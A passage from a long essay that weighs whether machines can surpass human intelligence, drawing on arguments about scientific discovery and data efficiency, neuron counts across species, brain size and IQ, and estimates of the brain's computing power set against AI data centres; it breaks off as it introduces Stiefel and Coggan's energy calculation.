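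But other programs have found such rules. In 2009, one from Cornell University worked out Newton's second law from the motion of a swinging pendulum, according to BBC Science Focus. Deccan Herald reports that Max Tegmark and Silviu-Marian Udrescu's system recovered all 100 formulas they had taken from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, using only data generated from them. These programs look for short formulas, which makes them much more likely to find a simple law if there is one. People had already chosen the quantities to measure, though, and choosing mass and acceleration was a large part of Newton's achievement.

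In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, separates discovery into three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a rule in many examples, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had very little data that Newton's theory couldn't explain, so Zahavy argues that he couldn't have reached general relativity by induction, and he couldn't have deduced its axioms because they were his starting point. Zahavy believes that a language model could deduce the theory from those axioms but is structurally incapable of proposing them. His doubts are about language models rather than machines in general, and he suggests giving AI systems a realistic simulation of the physical world to learn from.

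The tests support the claims that no machine has yet been shown to make a leap like Einstein's and that a model can predict well without finding the simple law that explains its predictions. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that machines are "structurally incapable" of such leaps. Mullainathan himself sees real conceptual progress in a proof from May 2026, in which an AI system overturned an 80-year-old conjecture by introducing small new abstractions.

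### Learning from little data

People also learn from far fewer examples than language models do. By the age of 13, a child has encountered fewer than 100 million words, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on that amount of text. Llama 3 was trained on 11 trillion words, at least 110,000 times as many.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers poor generalization the central weakness of current AI. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what they can do, and said the field was returning to an age of research. Yet he expected researchers to build a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, and thought it would then become superhuman.

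LeCun similarly said throughout 2025 that larger language models would not reach human-level intelligence. He often says that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

However, comparing words leaves out what children see. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That comes to 115 trillion bytes, while Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens come to about 60 trillion at four bytes each. LeCun uses such figures to argue that text alone is too poor a source, but by the same figures, children may not learn from less data than language models do. Visual data doesn't fully explain why children need fewer words, though, because much of it is repetitive, and blind children learn to speak and reason without it.

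Evolution may have given children a head start. The human genome is too small to contain anything like a trained model, since its three billion letters hold only about 750 megabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with the brain. But the genome could still specify a good way of learning. If so, machines need a better algorithm, and more chips would help mainly by letting researchers try more ideas.

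Compute can replace some of the missing data. In the first BabyLM competition, in 2023, the best entries did better on the competition's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. They went over their 100 million words many times, so they used far more compute per word than usual. The tests mostly covered grammar and basic understanding, so the results don't show that a model could learn medicine from so little text.

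A machine also doesn't need to learn efficiently to surpass people, as long as it can get enough data. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000. The program learned much less from each game than a person does, but it could play as many games as it needed, and it became better than any human player. Nobody can produce a million new pandemics or a million histories of the same company, so inefficient learning matters most where data is scarce and experiments are slow.

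### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that no one can create human-like intelligence by training a machine on data, because the task would take an impossible amount of computation. If they are right, scaling up such training can never be enough.

They imagine an engineer who works under ideal conditions:

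- She can draw as many examples as she has time for, each consisting of a situation and an appropriate human response, without any errors.
- She can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.
- She has to produce a program no longer than some fixed size.
- The program only has to choose appropriate responses more often than random guessing would, by a margin that isn't negligible.
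- She has to finish in polynomial time, which means that the time may grow only as fast as some fixed power of the size of the situations, such as its square.

The last condition separates practical methods from impractical ones. For a situation that takes 300 bits to describe, 300² steps is only 90,000, but 2^300 steps is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The proof links the engineer's task to another problem. Suppose someone has a stream of data and knows that either a short program predicts it perfectly or no short program does much better than chance. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues show that the engineer's learning method could tell the cases apart, so it cannot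 exist on the standard assumption that those problems have no fast solution. They conclude that the AI systems people build in the near future will be at best "decoys".

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy points out a gap in this argument. The proof requires a method to work for every pattern linking situations to responses, including patterns designed to be as hard as possible, but an engineer only needs a method that works on human behaviour. Similarly, finding the shortest route through a thousand towns is extremely hard in general but trivial if all the towns lie along one straight road. To repair the proof, van Rooij and colleagues would have to define "human-like" precisely and show that human behaviour contains the hard patterns. They would also have to consider that each real learning method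 favours some patterns over others, and may favour the ones that occur in human behaviour.

This seems to refute the proof as it stands. The proof doesn't depend on the responses being human, so the same reasoning would show that no one can train a machine to recognise handwritten digits, even though engineers have done so for decades. However, Guerzhoy doesn't show that human-like behaviour is easy to learn, and learning it could still turn out to be intractable.

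Van Rooij and colleagues also accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so they don't deny premise 1. Their theorem is about imitating people, but a system that surpassed people more generally might not resemble them. AlphaGo Zero surpassed human Go players without learning from any human games.

### Building without understanding

A general reply to all of these critics is that people don't need to know the principles of intelligence to build something intelligent. The human brain evolved without anyone understanding or designing it. Engineers who train a neural network often can't explain how the finished network does what it does. Similarly, breeders improved crops and livestock for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, and steam engines pumped water out of mines more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory behind them in 1824.

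The objection fails in its simplest form. If nobody knows the brain's principles, nobody can be sure that a machine uses them, but it could still be using them, or others that work as well.

Evolution's success in producing intelligence doesn't imply that present methods will succeed, because evolution was a different process and had billions of years and a whole planet to work with. Without a theory, engineers also can't calculate where their method will stop working, so they have to keep building larger systems to find out.

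Dreyfus called his 1965 paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and alchemists also worked without understanding. They discovered useful acids and improved distillation, but no furnace could have turned their lead into gold, because heating and mixing substances doesn't change one element into another. Physicists in California did make gold in 1980, using a particle accelerator to convert tiny amounts of bismuth. They needed a different method as well as far more energy per atom than any alchemist had.

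## Whether larger brains are more intelligent

If premise 2 is right, a larger brain of the same design should be more intelligent. Brains are the only natural test of this, since they range from about a milligram in honeybees to almost eight kilograms in sperm whales.

Brain size alone explains little about intelligence. A cow's brain is more than 100 times as large as a mouse's, but cows aren't smarter, according to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*. Part of the reason is that a larger body has more skin to feel with and more muscle to control. Biologists have therefore often divided a species' brain mass by the mass they would expect in a mammal of its weight. People score 7.5 on this scale, bottlenose dolphins 5.3 and oxen 0.5. This scale puts people at the top, but it's an odd way to measure computation, because a species that evolved a heavier body would score lower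 even if its brain stayed the same. Neurons do most of the computing, so it makes more sense to count them.

### Counting the neurons

A brain has too many neurons to count one by one, and they are so unevenly spread that a few samples can mislead. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel got around the second problem by turning brains into soup. She and Roberto Lent developed a method called the isotropic fractionator, which has four steps:

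1. Cut the brain into blocks and grind each one up in detergent. This destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei whole, and each cell has one nucleus.
2. Add a dye that makes DNA glow, and shake the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread.
3. Count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope, then multiply up to the full volume.
4. Add an antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons, to find out what fraction of the cells were neurons.

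For example, if a sample of 0.0001 millilitres contains 200 nuclei, then 100 millilitres contain 200 million. If 40% of those came from neurons, the block had 80 million neurons.

By this method, the average human brain has about 86 billion neurons, of which about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in perception, planning and language. The 86 billion figure came from the brains of four men, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion.

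In most mammals, neurons get larger as brains do, so the number of neurons grows more slowly than the brain's mass. In primates, most neurons stay small. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the mass of the cortex grows roughly in proportion to N^1.09 in primates and N^1.58 in other mammals, where N is the number of neurons in the cortex. Ten times as many neurons need a cortex about 12 times as heavy in a primate, but about 38 times as heavy in another mammal. A rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

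The human brain roughly follows the primate rule. Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain*, concludes that it has an unusual number of neurons but is built like other primate brains. The primate formula predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons from the mass of the whole brain, but the count is 16.3 billion. People have fewer cortical neurons than the rule predicts, so human intelligence can't be explained by neurons that are unusually tightly packed for a primate.

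### The same design, enlarged

Herculano-Houzel's work can support the view that scale is what matters. *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligent AI, stresses in its introduction that the human brain is remarkable for its number of neurons and not for its cellular make-up. A person has about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee, which has six or seven billion. If the human brain is an enlarged version of the same design, then the step from fishing for termites to doing algebra came largely from adding more of the same parts.

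Herculano-Houzel also thinks limited calories, rather than brain design, kept other apes from evolving more neurons. Great apes may already spend eight hours a day looking for food. She thinks our ancestors could feed more neurons only after they learned to cook, which gets more calories out of the same food.

However, the primate rule describes how many neurons fit into a given mass of brain, not how they connect, so two brains that follow it could be wired very differently. People also have long childhoods in which others teach them. Someone who grew up without language or schooling would have about as many neurons as anyone else but couldn't do algebra. The extra neurons may have mattered mostly because they let people build up knowledge over generations.

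### Elephants, whales, Neanderthals and birds

Other species show that both the number of neurons and their location matter. The mammal figures in this table come from Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues. The bird figures come from Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, who used the same method in 2016 to count neurons in the pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex.

| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in cortex or pallium | Those neurons per gram of brain |
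|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion | 11 million |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion | 14 million |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 g | 1.7 billion | 18 million |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion | 1.3 million |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion | 1.2 million |
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion | 85 million |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.9 billion | 90 million |

An elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that 251 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. The elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as the human cortex. So the total number of neurons can't be what makes an animal intelligent, but the number in the cortex could be.

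The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, is a harder case for that view. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that its neocortex, the main part of the cortex, has over 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human number and more than any other mammal studied. They used stereology, counting neurons in small windows on slices of brain and multiplying up. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think that studies of this kind sampled too little of the brain. An earlier one estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion cortical neurons after counting no more than 215 neurons per brain. Avelino-de-Souza's group dissolved half of a minke whale's brain, doubled the result and got 3.2 billion.

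By their reasoning, a pilot whale should have only about three billion cortical neurons. That is a prediction, not a count, and their one minke whale belongs to a different branch of the whale family. If the figure of 37 billion is right, either pilot whales are far more intelligent than anyone has shown, or having many cortical neurons isn't enough for high intelligence.

Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, but so far they are weak evidence either way on whether larger brains are more intelligent. Their brains haven't survived, so nobody can count their neurons, though by the primate rule they would have had about as many as we do. Their extinction around 40,000 years ago isn't much of a test of their intelligence, because a small population can die out for other reasons. Their brains may also have developed differently from ours. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported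 that the usual modern version of a gene called TKTL1 leads developing brain tissue to produce more neurons than the Neanderthal version does. Other researchers replied that some people alive today carry the Neanderthal version.

Crows and parrots behave much more cleverly than their small brains would suggest. According to *Bird brains*, songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar size, and more of them are in the forebrain. A macaw's brain weighs less than a quarter of a rhesus monkey's, yet its pallium has slightly more neurons than the monkey's cortex. This supports using neuron count rather than brain weight to compare the intelligence of different species.

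But the number of neurons doesn't fully explain birds' intelligence. Ravens have only about a fifth as many of these neurons as chimpanzees, yet *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens did about as well as great apes on a set of mental tests. The tests may have been too easy to separate the species. Ravens' neurons may also communicate faster because they are tightly packed, or their brains may be organised to get more out of each neuron.

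Researchers disagree about how closely neuron counts track intelligence. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues call the number of neurons in the cortex or pallium the strongest anatomical correlate of mental ability across vertebrates. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* calls the evidence ambiguous even for primates. It notes that experiments with guppies selected for brain size support a link between more neurons and better performance, while a study of mice found none.

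### Brain volume and test scores

Comparing people mostly avoids the problem of different brain designs. In 1991, the first study to use brain scans found a correlation of 0.51 between brain volume and intelligence in 40 students, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Larger samples gave lower correlations. *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015) combined 88 studies covering more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so brain volume accounted for about 6% of the variation in test scores.

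Even 0.24 may be slightly too high, because researchers had often left weak results unpublished. The average correlation was 0.30 in published results and 0.17 in unpublished ones. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues later repeated the analysis with over 26,000 people and got 0.24 again (*Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, 2022).

Nave, Jung and colleagues registered their analysis in advance for *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (2019), which avoided the problem of unpublished results. They had brain scans of 13,608 British adults and their scores on a two-minute reasoning test of 13 questions. After adjusting for sex, age, height and ancestry, they found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and score, or up to 0.25 after correcting for the unreliability of such a short test. Brain volume explained about 2% of the variation in scores beyond what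 the other factors explained. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with a score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about two IQ points.

With a correlation of 0.24, brain size predicts very little about one person's IQ. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average has a larger brain than about 84% of people. The best guess for their IQ is 0.24 standard deviations above average, or 103.6, but 95% of people with brains that size would score between about 75 and 132, compared with 71 and 129 for people in general. Guessing that the one with the larger brain of two strangers has the higher IQ would be right about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

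It is also unclear how much of the relationship is causal. Good nutrition, for example, might improve both brain size and test scores. In 2019, James Lee and colleagues partly ruled out such explanations by comparing siblings. The sibling with the larger brain still tended to score higher, with a correlation of about 0.18. But men have larger brains than women on average and score about the same. People with megalencephaly, a condition that enlarges the brain, typically score lower than average, as the University of Vienna's *Larger brains do not lead to high IQs* points out.

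A large increase in brain size could have a large effect on intelligence even though the correlation between the two is small, because most people's brains are within about 10% of the average size. If the trend that Nave and colleagues found continued in a straight line, an extra 1,500 cubic centimetres, roughly a doubling, would add about 31 IQ points. But nobody has a brain that large, and the trend seemed to weaken or disappear at the extremes of their sample.

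Scans also measure brain volume, not the number of neurons. *When larger brains do not have more neurons* found that, within a strain, mice with larger brains did not tend to have more neurons. In people, cortical neuron counts vary much more than brain volume does. *The uniqueness of the human brain* cites one study in which the counts ranged from 10 to 25 billion. Studies of brain volume can't show whether these differences in neuron count affect intelligence.

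### Why a larger brain brings diminishing returns

If every neuron in a brain connected to every other, the number of connections would grow much faster than the number of neurons. Ten neurons would need 90 connections, and twenty would need 380. Large brains don't have room for that many connections, so they consist of tightly linked groups of neurons with relatively few long connections between the groups.

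Signals also have further to travel in a larger brain. A neuron sends its signals along a fibre called an axon, and thicker axons are faster, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster. Speed therefore grows roughly with the square root of width. If a brain became twice as long, wide and tall, signals would have to travel twice as fast to cross it as quickly as before, so the axons would have to be four times as thick. Each axon would also be twice as long, so it would take up 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 times as much space, while the brain would have only eight times the volume.

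Real brains are a compromise between fast signals and compact wiring. Species with larger brains have thicker axons, but not thick enough to prevent longer delays. White matter, which is mostly wiring, still grows faster with brain size than grey matter, which does most of the computing. Communication already uses four-fifths of the energy in the human cortex.

Smaller neurons would shorten the distances, but biology also limits how small they can be. A neuron fires when protein gates in its membrane open, and heat sometimes opens one by accident. In an axon thinner than about 150 to 200 nanometres, one accidental opening can set off a false signal.

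Several of these problems also affect computer clusters, in which many chips work on the same job. A signal takes about half a microsecond to travel through 100 metres of optical fibre, and a two-gigahertz processor runs about 1,000 cycles in that time. Moving a number from one chip to another takes far more energy than multiplying it. Engineers can't give every pair of chips its own cable either, so they also build tightly linked groups of chips. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, it got about 430 trillion operations a second from each chip with 8,192 chips, and about 400 trillion with 16,384, so doubling the number of chips made the cluster about 1.86 times as fast.

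Neurons are larger in most large brains, but transistors don't get larger when more chips are added. Unlike axons, optical fibres don't need to be thicker to keep signals fast over longer distances. Very small transistors have a problem similar to that of thin axons, because one stray atom can change how they behave, but engineers can change the materials or the design. Clusters become less efficient as they grow, but they don't face all the trade-offs that would make an enormous brain impractical.

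### From brains to machines

The evidence from brains supports premise 2 most strongly when the brains being compared share a design. Extra size then seems to help, modestly among people and perhaps a great deal among primates. When designs differ, organisation can matter more than size, since ravens keep up with apes despite having much smaller brains.

Applying these findings to AI requires an analogy between brains and neural networks, and it isn't obvious which parts correspond. A weight in a neural network is more like a connection between neurons than like a neuron. Developers can also give a network far more training when they enlarge it, whereas a person with a large brain still has only one childhood in which to learn. Even if the correspondence were clear, people have only about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, so comparing the two species can't show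 what a thousandfold increase would do. AI researchers can test the effect of size much more directly than biologists can, by enlarging a network while keeping its design and training data the same.

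## How much computing a brain does, compared with machines

Premise 3 is that machines can get far more computation and energy than a brain. The energy part is already true. Most estimates of the human brain's power fall between 10 and 20 watts, according to Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), and perhaps 40% of that goes to upkeep, such as making proteins. The largest AI data center in operation, Colossus 2, has a power capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI. That would power about 47 million brains at 20 watts each.

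A machine could use far more power than a brain and still compute less, if it used the power inefficiently. To compare how much they compute, researchers have to estimate how many floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) a computer would need to do what a brain does. This is hard because neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, and nobody knows which processes in a brain matter for thinking.

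### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software. The method he trusts most adds up the signals that neurons send each other:

1. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which are the connections between neurons.
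2. An average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so signals cross synapses about 10^13 to 10^15 times a second in total.
3. A computer might need 1 to 100 FLOP to work out the effect of each crossing, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The computer also has to calculate when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, or 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons.

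A neuron can fire hundreds of times a second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to run all its neurons that fast. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) cites a calculation that an average of more than about three spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the brain has.

The biggest uncertainty is how much detail a simulation needs. A classic model of a neuron, by Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, takes about 1,200 FLOP to simulate a millisecond of activity, while a simpler model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13. Simulating 100 billion neurons would therefore take 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s with the Hodgkin–Huxley model and 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s with Izhikevich's. If every synapse needed its own Hodgkin–Huxley model, the total would be about 10^21 FLOP/s.

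Researchers could help settle this by simulating a simple animal's nervous system accurately, then removing details until the simulation stopped behaving like the animal. The obvious candidate is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of its connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes models that reproduce some of the worm's behaviours, but says it is still an open question which biological details matter.

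Counting parts can also give far too high an estimate. Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, has about 21 billion transistors and runs at about 1.5 billion cycles a second. Counting every transistor once per cycle gives about 3 × 10^19 operations a second, but the chip performs only about 10^14 FLOP/s, about 300,000 times fewer. A similar count of a brain's synapses could include a lot of activity that a well-written program wouldn't need to copy.

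### Scaling up from the eye

Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up to the whole brain. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) uses the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec's earlier estimate, scaled by the number of neurons instead, was 10^13.

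The retina does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object is going. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. To get from the retina to the whole brain, researchers multiply by between a thousand and a million, depending on whether they scale by weight, neurons, synapses or energy. Estimates of the brain's computing based on the retina can therefore range from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

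Carlsmith also made an estimate based on the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes send to the brain. An efficient program takes about 10^9 FLOP to label a photograph, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed would take about 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up, he had to guess how much of the visual cortex's work consists of labelling images, and how much larger the program would have to be to do it as well as a person. He compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, and calls his guesses "very made-up". The resulting estimates range from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

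### Carlsmith's conclusion and later estimates

Physics gives a rough upper bound on the computing needed to match a brain. Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on 20 watts at body temperature could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 ordinary FLOP/s. Matching a brain could in principle take more, because the brain's operations may not erase information the way a chip's do, but Carlsmith found that several experts were confident it would take far less.

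Overall, he thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain. He puts the probability that more than 10^21 is required at less than 10%. He stresses that he isn't a neuroscientist, that the experts he consulted weren't a representative sample, and that the field has no consensus. His figures are for how much computing would be enough, and a cleverer program than the brain's might need much less.

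Later papers haven't narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 and says the question has no canonical answer. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) puts the brain at 10^18 operations a second. The highest of these estimates, in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), runs from 8.6 × 10^16 to 6.2 × 10^18. That range comes partly from assuming that neurons fire as fast as they physically can, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. Carlsmith's average rate is at least a thousand times lower, so the two estimates differ mainly in whether they count maximum or average firing.

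### How many brains fit in a data centre

Nvidia's B200, a chip in wide use in 2026, can perform up to about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. If each chip uses 2,000 watts, including its share of cooling and networking, a data centre the size of Colossus 2 could run about 473,000 of them, for a total of about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

| If a brain does | One chip equals | The data centre equals | Computation per watt |
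|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 250 brains | 120 million brains | Chip 2.5 times better |
| 10^15 FLOP/s | 2.5 brains | 1.2 million brains | Brain 40 times better |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 1/40 of a brain | 12,000 brains | Brain 4,000 times better |
| 10^21 FLOP/s | 1/400,000 of a brain | About one brain | Brain 40 million times better |

If 10^17 FLOP/s or less is enough to match a brain, the computation part of premise 3 is already true by a wide margin. If it takes 10^21 FLOP/s, the world's largest AI data centre can barely match one person. Carlsmith thinks a requirement that high is unlikely, but he doesn't rule it out.

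These figures assume that every chip runs at full speed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, its chips ran at about 40% of their maximum. At that rate, the data centre would equal fewer than half as many brains, but this reduction is small compared with the 100-million-fold difference between the estimates.

### The energy it takes to learn

In February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered complaints about the energy used in training AI by saying that training a human takes a lot of energy too. He counted 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time.

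A 20-watt brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years. The whole body, on 2,000 kilocalories a day, uses about 17,000 in the same time. Meta reported that training the largest Llama 3 model took 30.84 million chip-hours. Each chip drew up to 700 watts, so the chips alone used up to about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours. That is as much energy as more than 6,000 brains, or about 1,300 whole bodies, use in 20 years. Newer runs can use far more. A data centre that drew 946 megawatts for 100 days would use as much energy as 650,000 brains do in 20 years.

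The gap in computation is smaller. A brain that did 10^15 FLOP/s would do about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 20 years. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 60 times as much. The ratio rises to 6,000 with the low estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain, but at 10^17 FLOP/s Meta used less than the brain would in 20 years.

Altman also counted the evolution of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, since they made today's people possible. But a model trained on human writing depends on those people too, so counting it doesn't favour either side.

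His better argument is that developers train a model once and then use it many times. He suggested comparing the energy a trained model and a person each need to answer a question, and he thought AI had probably caught up by that measure. In 2025 he said an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. A brain uses that much in about a minute, and a whole body in about 13 seconds. So by his figure, the model uses less energy than a brain on any question that would take a person more than a minute. But he didn't explain how OpenAI had calculated the figure, and a model that reasons at length about a hard problem uses much more than the average query.

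### Memory and communication

FLOP/s measures only how fast a computer calculates. A computer also has to store numbers and move them to where they are needed, and it can be far ahead of a brain on one of these three tasks and far behind on another. Moving information, which FLOP/s doesn't measure, takes most of the energy in the human cortex.

Machines compare much less well with brains on memory than on calculation. A synapse seems to store about five bits, so if we generously allow one byte for each, the brain stores 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. A B200 chip has about 192 billion bytes of fast memory. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one chip calculates as fast as two or three brains, but it would take about 500 to 5,000 chips to match one brain's memory. The data centre therefore equals between 90 and 900 brains in memory, compared with 1.2 million in calculation speed.

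Memory has been a practical problem for people who simulate brains. Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapses in one simulation, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. Zanichelli and colleagues say that the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains are now memory and the speed of the links between chips, not raw processing power. Memory is less of a limit when running many identical copies of a model, because copies on the same chips can share one stored set of weights.

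A fast chip can also be idle while it waits for numbers to arrive from memory. If a language model fills a B200's memory with 96 billion 16-bit weights and uses all of them for every word it writes, reading them takes about 24 milliseconds per word. In that time the chip could do 60 trillion calculations, but one word needs only about 0.2 trillion, so the chip works at 0.3% of its capacity. Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so that the chip does more work each time it reads the weights.

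Machines do better on communication. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, roughly estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The V100 moves about 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory, 10 times the brain's short-distance figure, and 3 × 10^11 to other chips, 300 times the long-distance figure. Carlsmith didn't check these figures and puts little weight on them.

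AI Impacts, a research group, estimated the brain's FLOP/s from the rate of communication between its neurons. It counted each signal crossing a synapse as one step through a network, then multiplied the brain's steps per second by the ratio of FLOP/s to steps per second in supercomputers. This gave about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, somewhat higher than Carlsmith's central estimate. The calculation assumes that evolution balanced computing against communication as engineers do, and there is little reason to expect that.

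### A machine need not copy neurons

In 2015, the physicist Lawrence Krauss argued that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, close to the power all of humanity uses. Anders Sandberg replied that this implied at least 4 × 10^20 operations a second, more than most estimates of what the brain does. A machine built from Nvidia B200 chips, at 2,000 watts per chip, would need about 800 watts to do 10^15 FLOP/s.

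Sandberg's main objection was that Krauss had assumed machines must do mental work the way brains do. Adding up a list of a thousand numbers might take a person an hour, during which the brain uses about 72,000 joules. A computer needs about a thousand additions. At 25 billionths of a joule each, Sandberg's average for computers of the time, they take 0.000025 joules, almost three billion times less. The brain does an enormous amount of computation during that hour, but hardly any of it is addition. Simulating every neuron of a person adding up the list would require energy for all of that computation.

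Arithmetic is the most favourable case for machines, because people designed computers to do it. Machines compare much less well in driving, where Brooks's figure of 2,500 watts for a self-driving car's computers is more than 100 times the power a driver's whole brain uses. Sandberg accepts that nobody can say how much computation intelligence requires until somebody understands it. His argument shows that estimates of the brain's FLOP/s don't set a minimum for machines, but it doesn't show that every mental task can be done with much less computation.

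### What was missing

In 2008, the Roadrunner supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory became the first to sustain 10^15 FLOP/s on a standard test. Ten years later, Summit reached about 2 × 10^17, according to the table in *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends*. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, a machine with enough raw speed to match a person has existed since 2008, but neither Roadrunner nor Summit had anything like human intelligence.

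Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* considers the possibility that somebody will discover the "secret sauce" of AI when the necessary processing power is already cheap and plentiful. AI researchers call this a hardware overhang. In that case, something other than a lack of compute would have been holding machines back.

Possible explanations are that the central estimate is too low, that these machines lacked something other than speed, such as memory, or that they were fast enough to run a mind but not to train one. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that took about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Even if Roadrunner had learned as efficiently as a person, it would have needed 20 years to do as much computation as a 20-year-old's brain has done.

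Researchers in 2008 also didn't know what to run. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, took roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP to train by outside estimates. Roadrunner at full speed could have done that in a little over three weeks. The main obstacle was the method, because the transformer, the network design that GPT-2 uses, wasn't invented until 2017. The largest Llama 3 model also needed far more computation than any machine in 2008 could supply, and training it would have taken Roadrunner about 1,200 years.

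The transformer itself may have depended on cheaper compute. The researchers who developed it could test it on a single machine with eight chips, and their larger version took only three and a half days to train. If each experiment had needed a supercomputer, they could have tried far fewer ideas. Moravec expected in 1976 that more computing power would help researchers in this way.

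## Whether energy and hardware run out first

Premise 3 could still fail if a machine more intelligent than people needed more power or chips than anyone could supply. Hinton argues that machines that can copy themselves exactly use a lot of energy. The neuroscientists Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan think the energy requirement is impossibly high. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023), they calculate that a superintelligence running on present-day chips would need hundreds, and perhaps trillions, of times more power than the United States can generate.

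### Stiefel and Coggan's calculation

They start from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in biological detail.

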